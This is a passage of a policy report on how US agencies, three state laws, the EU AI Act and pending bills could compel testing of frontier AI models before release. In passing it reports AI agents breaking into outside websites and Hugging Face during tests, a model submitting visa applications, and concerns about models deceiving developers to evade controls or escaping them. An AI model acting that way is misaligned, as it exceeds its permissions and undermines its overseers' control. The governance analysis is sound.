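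The FTC would have a hard case to make. It could show that people can't reasonably avoid being hacked by a stranger who uses the model. But a useful model also has large benefits, and the criminal who misuses it is more directly responsible for the harm than the developer. LawAI notes that the FTC has sued companies for giving others the means to deceive consumers, but the current commission has retreated from that approach. In December 2025 it set aside the FTC's order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. The developer would also invoke the major questions doctrine, since Congress has never clearly given the FTC the power to decide which AI models Americans may use. And the FTC would need evidence about the model before it went to court.

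Settlements may be more useful in practice. According to LawAI, the FTC sued companies with poor data security and settled most of the cases on terms that required better practices and outside audits. It also made some companies delete models they had built with illegally collected data. A settlement with an AI developer could similarly require independent testing of each new model. The developer would pay no civil penalty for most first violations, but it could owe more than $50,000 for each violation of the settlement.

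The FTC may now be collecting evidence for such a case. On September 30, 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, after several disclosed that their AI agents had hacked outside websites (Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026)). Two weeks later it issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, a spokesperson confirmed (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios, citing one unnamed source, reported that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and called for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing. The FTC also planned to make executives testify.

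These subpoenas are civil investigative demands, which the FTC uses to look for violations of the law. The FTC can conduct a section 6(b) study even if it isn't looking for violations.

The investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). An outside evaluator may hold results that a developer never published, so investigating the evaluator is an efficient way to find them. But a developer that expects a regulator to read an evaluator's files may give the evaluator less access.

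The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, which demanded incident reports in October after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the FTC can already subpoena the records of an incident once it learns of one.

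Officials can use the same powers for other political goals. In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy about alleged political bias in chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the agency's AI policy with its 1978 attempt to limit advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers. A developer under investigation for unsafe hacking tests could argue that officials really object to its chatbot's opinions. That argument could delay a well-drafted demand for documents but wouldn't defeat it.

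### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most American economic sanctions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes largely from abroad. He may then investigate, regulate, compel or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

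LawAI suggests two ways the President could use IEEPA for testing. The President could require foreign companies to meet safety requirements before selling AI models in the United States, or require American companies to undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. The second would resemble the testing conditions that BIS could attach to an export license, and it could take effect the day the President signed the order. Willful violators face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction.

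The Biden administration used IEEPA more modestly. In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report, within 15 days, any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of aiding malicious cyber activity.

The rule was still a proposal when President Biden left office. The rescission of Executive Order 14110 then removed the instruction to require the AI training reports. The identity checks had a second basis, an order that President Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term.

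Even if finalized, the rule would have required reports only about foreign customers. The reluctant company is American, so it could have rented a huge cluster without triggering a report. Reports would also have come from the cloud provider, which knows how much computing power a customer uses but may know little about what the resulting model can do.

This kind of reporting rule still has a fairly strong legal basis after the Supreme Court's tariff ruling, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The majority contrasted tariffs with the actions that IEEPA does list, which include "investigate," and a duty to report foreign transactions is a form of investigation. A requirement to test models before foreign sales has a weaker basis, but the statute's powers to regulate and prohibit transactions could support it without the inference the Court rejected, that a power to regulate includes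 a power to tax.

The opinion is less encouraging for more ambitious uses of IEEPA. Three justices wrote that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, and counted it against the tariffs that no president had used IEEPA to impose them in half a century. No president has used it to make an American company submit a product for testing, either. But those three justices are not a majority, and the three dissenters would have upheld even the tariffs, so the government would need only two more votes.

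A narrower objection may be harder to overcome. IEEPA doesn't let the President regulate personal communications or the exchange of "informational materials", such as publications and films. In 2020 federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok partly because of these exceptions. A chatbot's answers look a lot like informational material. Model weights are less clearly covered, because people can't read them and they serve mainly to make a computer run.

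None of this applies to the reluctant company before it releases its model. The company has no foreign customers for the model yet, and a foreign investor's shares in the company don't necessarily give that investor an interest in the model. The government would have a better argument if the company trained the model in a foreign-owned data center, but it would still be stretching a sanctions law to cover an American company's unreleased software.

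### Nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, and calls this information Restricted Data. Unlike most secrets, it can be restricted even if a private person worked it out without government help. LawAI points out that an advanced model might produce Restricted Data by combining public sources.

Anyone who discloses such data with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for up to ten years. The Attorney General can also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance. In 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work, a judge blocked it within days. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

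In theory, the Energy Department could use the Atomic Energy Act to license models. LawAI suggests a regulation under which the department would presume that a model is likely to produce Restricted Data unless it meets safety criteria. Developers of models that don't meet the criteria would need a permit, and the department could make testing a condition of the permit.

The First Amendment is the strongest objection, because courts are very suspicious of rules that require permission to speak or publish. The government would also struggle to show that a developer had "reason to believe" its model would help an enemy. The developer and the department may not know whether the model can produce nuclear secrets until someone tests it, and the Act gives the department no clear right to do so.

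Voluntary testing has worked better for nuclear weapons risks than in most areas, because the developer needs the government's help. A company can't check its model's answers about bomb design just by hiring a physicist, since the correct answers are classified. In 2024 Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal, test a Claude model in a classified setting. The two then developed a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the filter distinguished worrying questions from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early tests.

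President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum, since replaced, also told the Energy Department to develop the ability to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, including with classified tests. The department still has an advantage in this work because its laboratories employ people who may lawfully see classified answers.

That expertise wouldn't help much with the reluctant company, because the danger from its model is hacking. A test for nuclear risks wouldn't measure the model's hacking ability, even if the company agreed to it.

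### Regulators of particular uses

Other agencies regulate products or industries that use AI, and some have strong powers to demand evidence. Their authority usually depends on what a product is for, and the developer of a general-purpose model can often let its customers decide that.

Medical devices are the clearest example. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require the maker of a new high-risk device to prove that the device is safe and effective before selling it. The agency has 180 days by law to review the application. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, with some exceptions. The FDA can ask a court to stop sales of an unapproved device or seize the stock, and selling one can be a crime.

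Suppose a company builds a tool on Claude that reads X-rays. The FDA could demand evidence that the tool finds tumors reliably, and could refuse approval if the company couldn't explain how updates to the model would affect the results. Anthropic could give confidential technical information directly to the FDA without showing it to the company. But Anthropic could sell Claude for other purposes without FDA approval, and the FDA would have no reason to ask whether Claude could hack a power grid.

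Banking regulators also oversee how models are used. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to check the models they rely on, such as those that predict loan defaults, including models they buy from others. The guidance isn't binding law, but examiners can inspect a bank's records, and regulators can order the bank to correct unsafe practices and fine it if it doesn't.

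Bank regulators can also examine outside companies that perform certain services for banks, which could bring government examiners into an AI developer's offices. But the examination would concern the service the bank receives, so it wouldn't give examiners a clear right to access a model the bank doesn't use.

Car safety law offers a useful model for incident reporting. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires manufacturers to certify that their cars meet federal standards, but it doesn't approve cars before sale. Since 2021 it has also ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. It can fine companies that fail to report and force a recall of defective vehicles. An AI agency with similar powers could learn of incidents quickly and order a dangerous product off the market, but it would usually learn of the danger after the product was in use.

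A developer's best objection to any of these regulators is that a general-purpose model isn't a medical device, a bank or a car. An agency that tried to regulate the model itself would be stretching its statute, and since *Loper Bright* it could not count on judges to defer to its interpretation.

Private lawsuits over defective products come after an injury. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over her son's death. The threat of damages encourages companies to test their products and keep records of the results, but it doesn't give the government access to a model before release.

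### Why documents are easier to get than models

Most statutes that let agencies investigate companies authorize them to demand reports, records and testimony. Collecting old emails and test results can be expensive for a company, but courts have enforced such demands for decades and have rules for protecting trade secrets.

The FTC's subpoena power covers electronic files, so the agency could also try to demand a model's weights, which are files on a server. A court would probably refuse to enforce the demand, because a copy of the weights could be worth billions of dollars to a thief and the FTC doesn't need one to find out whether a company misled customers.

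Even with the files, the FTC would need powerful computers and specialists to test the model. It would also meet the same obstacle as an inspection under section 705, because an investigative demand normally makes a company hand over what it already has, not build a version without safeguards.

Testing a model at the company's offices raises a Fourth Amendment problem. Officials generally need a warrant, or must give the business some chance to object, before they inspect its premises without consent. Courts relax this rule for closely regulated industries such as mining and gun sales, but AI development has no comparable history of federal inspection.

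These powers are also harder to use before a model is released. The FTC protects consumers, IEEPA covers foreign transactions and the FDA reviews products for medical use, but an unreleased model may not have any consumers, foreign buyers or patients.

Civil litigation comes closer to compelled testing than most agency powers do. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, one side in a lawsuit can ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other side's electronic information. If the FTC sued a developer over false safety claims, it could ask to run its own tests on the model, perhaps on the company's servers with CAISI's experts as consultants. The judge would have to find the tests relevant and proportionate to the case, and could limit what the experts disclosed. The FTC would first need grounds for a lawsuit, and the process might take months.

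Until then, the developer's own test records may be the best evidence an agency can compel. They can be more revealing than a short government test, because the company's engineers can test an internal version without safeguards for as long as they like. An agency should ask for the test prompts, the full transcripts and the computing power spent on each attempt, because officials couldn't tell from a summary whether the model was unable to break into a server or the testers stopped trying too soon.

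## State laws and the EU AI Act

An agency that wants a developer's test records usually has to know enough to ask for them. Three American states and the European Union require developers to disclose some of this information without being asked, and their laws bind the leading American developers without any new act of Congress. The state laws mostly require reporting, while the EU's AI Act also lets officials demand access to a model and order it off the European market.

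### Three state laws on one template

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties. A developer must publish a safety framework, publish a report before it offers a new frontier model to others, send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.

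New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul thought it imposed broad duties without being specific enough. She signed it that December after legislators agreed to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed in March 2026, is much closer to California's law. Illinois followed on July 6 with SB 315. The same law firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds.

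The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Like the threshold in the 2023 federal order, this computing threshold misses some frontier models. Smaller companies that cross it have lighter duties. In New York, for example, they must publish reports about their models and report incidents, according to Davis Polk.

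| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (audits from January 1, 2028) |
| What large developers publish | Safety framework, report on each new frontier model | The same | The same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
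| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These fines are small for the companies they cover. In late 2025, OpenAI took in $1 million in revenue about every 26 minutes. A public finding that it broke a safety law would probably worry the company more than a fine.

None of the three laws makes a developer submit a model to a government tester, and none lets the state block a release.

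### What California would learn about the hacking model

SB 53 lets the reluctant company publish its report on the new model on the day of release, which would be too late to help a tester. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and describe to what extent outside evaluators took part, so readers might not learn that no outsider had tested the model until customers could already use it.

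A confidential filing might arrive earlier. California also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. If the company's engineers had been using the hacking model for months, a summary might mention it. But the company writes the summary, which covers risks from internal use, not what a criminal customer might do. The law also defines "catastrophic" narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

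Employees may be a better source than filings. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority. A safety researcher could therefore report such a danger to CAISI before any filing is due.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 would not have qualified on that ground, because nobody is known to have been hurt. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether OpenAI had to report the breach on that second ground depends on details of the model's behavior that lawyers could dispute.

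The most useful part of SB 53 for government testing may be its rule that a large developer must follow its own published framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework to give CAISI any model with strong hacking ability 30 days before release. If it then fails to do so, California can fine it. The law makes this voluntary promise enforceable, but the company can withdraw it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

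By December 2026, only California had been able to enforce its law, and for less than a year. Incident reports under that law are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public would not necessarily know about an inquiry.

### What an audit adds

Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent third party every year to check whether it is complying. Latham & Watkins notes that neither California nor New York has a similar requirement.

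An auditor can check a company's description of its own work against its records. For example, if the framework says that specialists will spend four weeks testing each new model's hacking ability, an auditor with access to the records could find that they spent only four days. The state would otherwise be unlikely to discover this, because the published report might give only the result.

A compliance audit doesn't have to include a test of the model, so a company that follows an undemanding framework could get a clean audit for a dangerous product. An annual audit may also come months after a release. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that has caused trouble in financial auditing for decades. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to Particle News, while trade groups objected to the lack of clear standards and the liability it might create. The objection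 about standards is reasonable, since two competent auditors could easily disagree about how much testing is enough. The delay until 2028 gives the industry and the state some time to settle that question.

### State filings in federal hands

SB 53 allows California to share incident reports with the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but doesn't require it to, and gives federal agencies no right to demand them. The sharing provision is written for incident reports, so it offers no clear way to share the internal-use summaries, which are more likely to mention an unreleased model.

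SB 53 also lets California accept a federal standard in place of its own, but only for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least as strict. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, even if that document doesn't require reports to California. A developer that makes this declaration and then fails to follow the federal document violates SB 53.

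California could give federal guidance some legal force by designating it as a standard. If NIST published an incident-reporting standard, no federal law would make developers follow it, but once California had designated it, a developer that opted into it could face a state fine for ignoring it. No similar mechanism exists for testing, so a federal guide to pre-deployment tests could not become binding this way.

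A state could go further and require developers to give CAISI or an approved evaluator access before release. Because the legislature would create the duty, courts would not have to decide whether an agency had read an old statute too broadly. A developer would also find it hard to avoid the law by leaving the state's market. State legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported when Illinois's governor signed SB 315. The state would still need someone to run the tests, since CAISI could decline. A state evaluator could not use the NSA's classified benchmark without federal help.

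### The federal effort to override state laws

President Trump has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In an order of December 11, 2025, he told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The order also created a Justice Department task force to sue states.

The order cannot by itself preempt state law, meaning displace it with federal law. Preemption requires a federal statute or a valid regulation issued under one, and Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI. The Justice Department can still ask a court to strike down a state law on constitutional grounds. It could argue that California is regulating commerce in other states, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, including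 pigs raised in other states.

A First Amendment challenge would have a better chance. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech and misinformation, because the law probably compelled them to speak about controversial subjects. A developer could similarly object to publishing its views on catastrophic risk. The objection would be weaker against disclosing facts about how a company tested a product, which look much more like ordinary commercial disclosure, and weaker still against confidential incident reports.

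So far the order has not stopped states from passing AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following July. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have essentially created a national framework. All three laws remained law in December 2026. Congress is a greater threat to them than the order, because several federal AI bills contain preemption clauses.

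### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest rules for such models cover those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. A model trained with 7.2 × 10^25 operations would be below California's threshold, but the EU's Act would presume that it has systemic risk.

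The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks after a model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice can come before training ends. This requirement does more than any other current law to help a government learn that a model exists.

The Commission acts through its AI Office. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out its powers over model providers:

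- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand the access this requires.
- Article 93 lets it tell a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it.
- Article 101 lets it fine a provider for breaking the rules, answering a request misleadingly or refusing access to a model.

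Fines under the EU AI Act can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, or 600 times California's $1 million maximum for one violation.

The AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives before it evaluates a model under Article 92. It can evaluate a model only to check compliance when documents haven't settled the matter, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU.

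The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on August 10, 2026, defines the access that officials can ask for when they evaluate a model. It can include an API, the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. Officials can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and more if the evaluation needs it. The company may not impose technical restrictions that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would show what the testers were doing, so that the company can't learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

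These rules settle several points still in doubt under American law. If a developer's engineers have a version of the model that never refuses requests, European officials can ask for it. If no such version exists, the rule against technical restrictions would at least support a demand to turn off the filters. It is less clear that the Commission could make a company retrain the model to remove refusals.

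Outside experts must be independent of the developer. The Commission looks at shared ownership, staff and money, and at any contract with the developer or a competitor in the 12 months before the evaluation. This precaution is sensible, but it could rule out many of the best evaluators, because private testing organizations get much of their experience working for the large developers.

### Models that are not yet on the market

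The EU's powers are weakest before release, when testing would be most useful. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Another provision more broadly excludes research, testing and development before that point. The reluctant company could argue that both exclusions cover its hacking model until launch day, even if it had to notify the Commission of the model's size.

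There are good arguments that the EU AI Act's duty to manage systemic risks begins while a model is still being developed. The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. A duty to manage development risks would mean little if it began only after development ended. The notice requirement also makes most sense if the Commission is supposed to act on the early warning.

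The 2026 regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens formal proceedings, if it makes a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The provider could challenge the order in the EU's courts, and might argue that the Commission had used a procedural regulation to give itself the power to stop releases in advance.

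The company could also avoid the issue by not offering the model in Europe. It would lose European revenue, possibly for only a few months, but American customers could still use the model.

### The first months of enforcement

The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2, 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2, 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

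The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received requests, most of which were not already in informal contact with the office.

OpenAI and Anthropic came under closer scrutiny because their models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people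 use their models. By November the Commission was asking the two companies how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The Commission may next open formal proceedings, possibly in December or January, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Because the incidents happened during tests, lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. The sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A ruling on that theory would matter more than the fine because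 it would show how far the Act applies to a laboratory's work before a model is released.

The European Commission has not announced any use of its strongest powers against OpenAI or Anthropic, though a spokesman said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. European testers got access to both companies' most advanced models that month through ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic appears to have given access voluntarily, since it had offered ENISA its Mythos model before the new powers took effect. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) describes how long the access took. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to its partners in June, so this was not pre-deployment testing.

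Staffing limits how much the AI Office can do. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare cites a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain, which recommends that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that companies still decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices that each company would have to explain. This would cost little and would help testers see where to look first. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. This would give officials a much better view of unreleased models but would need the companies'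 consent or a stronger legal basis.

### The Code of Practice

Most developers show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Among American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the rules would stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. Meta must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way.

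The safety chapter comes closer than any American rule to requiring outside tests before release. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to its own tests, with two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a similar model that has already been through the Code's risk assessment.
- The company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find any.

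Both exceptions are reasonable, but they leave the company considerable discretion, because it makes the initial judgment about whether its new model is similar enough to an old one and whether any evaluator who responds to its call is qualified. The European Commission's AI Office has tried to reduce the second problem by publishing *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

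The company must also give the AI Office a report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards by the time it releases the model in the EU, though it may sometimes take up to 15 more business days. If the reluctant company had signed the Code and planned a European launch, it would have to find an outside tester or explain why it hadn't. The tester would not have to be a government body, and the AI Office would probably see the results too late to influence the launch.

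### Whether the results could reach Washington

The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission may share this information with a foreign regulator only where necessary and only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. CAISI is a testing center without regulatory powers, so it might not qualify as a regulator even if the two governments made such an arrangement. Officials could more easily exchange test methods or general warnings that reveal no company's secrets.

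American agencies have a simpler route, because the developer keeps a copy of whatever it sends to the EU's AI Office. The FTC could use a section 6(b) order to demand the developer's model report and its answers to the Office. The developer could hardly claim that collecting these documents was a burden, since it would already have assembled them. The order would not give American officials access to the model, and they would have to wait until the developer had prepared the documents. But they would get better answers by asking for specific European filings than by guessing what tests the company had run.

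## Bills in Congress that would require testing

Congress could settle most disputes about agency authority by requiring developers to submit frontier models for testing. Members of both parties have introduced or drafted bills with similar aims, but none had become law by December 2026. The bills differ on who should do the testing and who should be able to block a release after a bad result.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

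In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill with the clearest testing mandate. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing program in the Energy Department. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused would owe at least $1 million a day and could not lawfully release the model.

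This bill would give the government more access than any of the other proposals. The duty covers a developer that has taken steps to start a training run, so the reluctant company couldn't argue that the law didn't apply to its unreleased hacking model. Once the department had the weights, its testers could train away the model's refusals themselves, so the government wouldn't have to order the company to build a version without safeguards. But foreign spies would badly want the department's copies of the weights, and the bill contains no rules for protecting those copies.

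The bill is much weaker on what happens after testing. It blocks a release only if the developer fails to take part, so a developer that cooperated fully could release its model the day after an alarming report. The bill doesn't set a minimum testing period either. The sponsors designed the program mainly to inform Congress. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing. It would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, up to and including nationalization. The program would end after seven years.

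The department could propose a different definition of a covered model, but the change would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. This is a serious weakness because the bill's computing threshold already misses some frontier models. The bill has no clause on state law. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the bill since it was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the same day.

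### The FRONTIER Act and its forerunner

The main House proposal started as part of a much larger one, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the act on June 4, 2026. The 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In exchange, frontier developers would have had to report on their models and submit to third-party audits, with civil penalties for noncompliance (DLA Piper's *US Federal*). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the audits would have taken place twice a year and that House Democrats opposed the draft within hours.

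On July 23 the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill based on that work, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its threshold is also 10^26 operations, but its requirements depend on the developer's size. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model by the day of release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer would also need a published safety framework and an annual compliance audit. A "very large" developer is one that, over the past three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It would have to hire an "independent verification organization", the bill's term for an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

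The licensed evaluator would judge whether the company's safety measures were adequate and report to Commerce at least every six months. The company would have to give the evaluator access to its records, staff and systems, and the assessment would include models the company used only internally. The evaluator might therefore find the hacking model before its release. But the bill doesn't require a test before each release and gives CAISI no role.

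The evaluations would also start late. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year after the first license to hire an evaluator. If the president signed the bill in mid-2027 and Commerce issued the first license as soon as its rules were due, the first report might not arrive until mid-2029. Developers that broke these rules would owe up to $1 million a day for each violation.

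The bill's most powerful section would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This section would apply from the day the bill became law. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. Such an order would lapse within 45 days unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violating either order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring ten years in prison.

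The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of serious harm, and an imminent one as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". Read literally, a risk that exists now would count as imminent even if the harm were a year away.

The same section would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. This would rule out another export-control letter like the one to Anthropic if officials cited a danger of catastrophe. It would not clearly rule out a letter that cited a smaller danger or the risk of diversion to foreign spies. An administration that wanted to avoid the bill's procedures would therefore have reason to understate its concerns.

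Commerce could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the emergency power would probably cover fewer of the dangerous models over time.

The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning safety disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. It would also bar state laws requiring developers to give outsiders access to a model, so California could not adopt its own testing mandate. States could argue from the word "new" that their existing laws would survive, but the bill would bar them from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue developers for penalties.

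The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on July 23, and LegiScan lists no later action (*US HB9925*). In August, one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

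### A shutdown bill and a company's draft

Also on July 23, a bipartisan group of House members introduced a "kill switch" bill in response to the OpenAI models' breach of Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The government could also restrict a model without shutting it down (Baeza Garcia 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Neither power would help much with a model the department didn't know about. If Congress passed both July bills as written, they would conflict, because the FRONTIER Act doesn't recognize a power under another law to stop a model over an imminent catastrophe unless that law expressly refers to the FRONTIER Act.

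Anthropic's proposal became public in October, when Politico obtained a confidential draft the company had shared with congressional offices. Under it, evaluators would register with Commerce and periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

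The listed risks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model that escapes its developer's control. The harm would have to exceed the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act. Commerce would have to persuade a judge in Washington to stop the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

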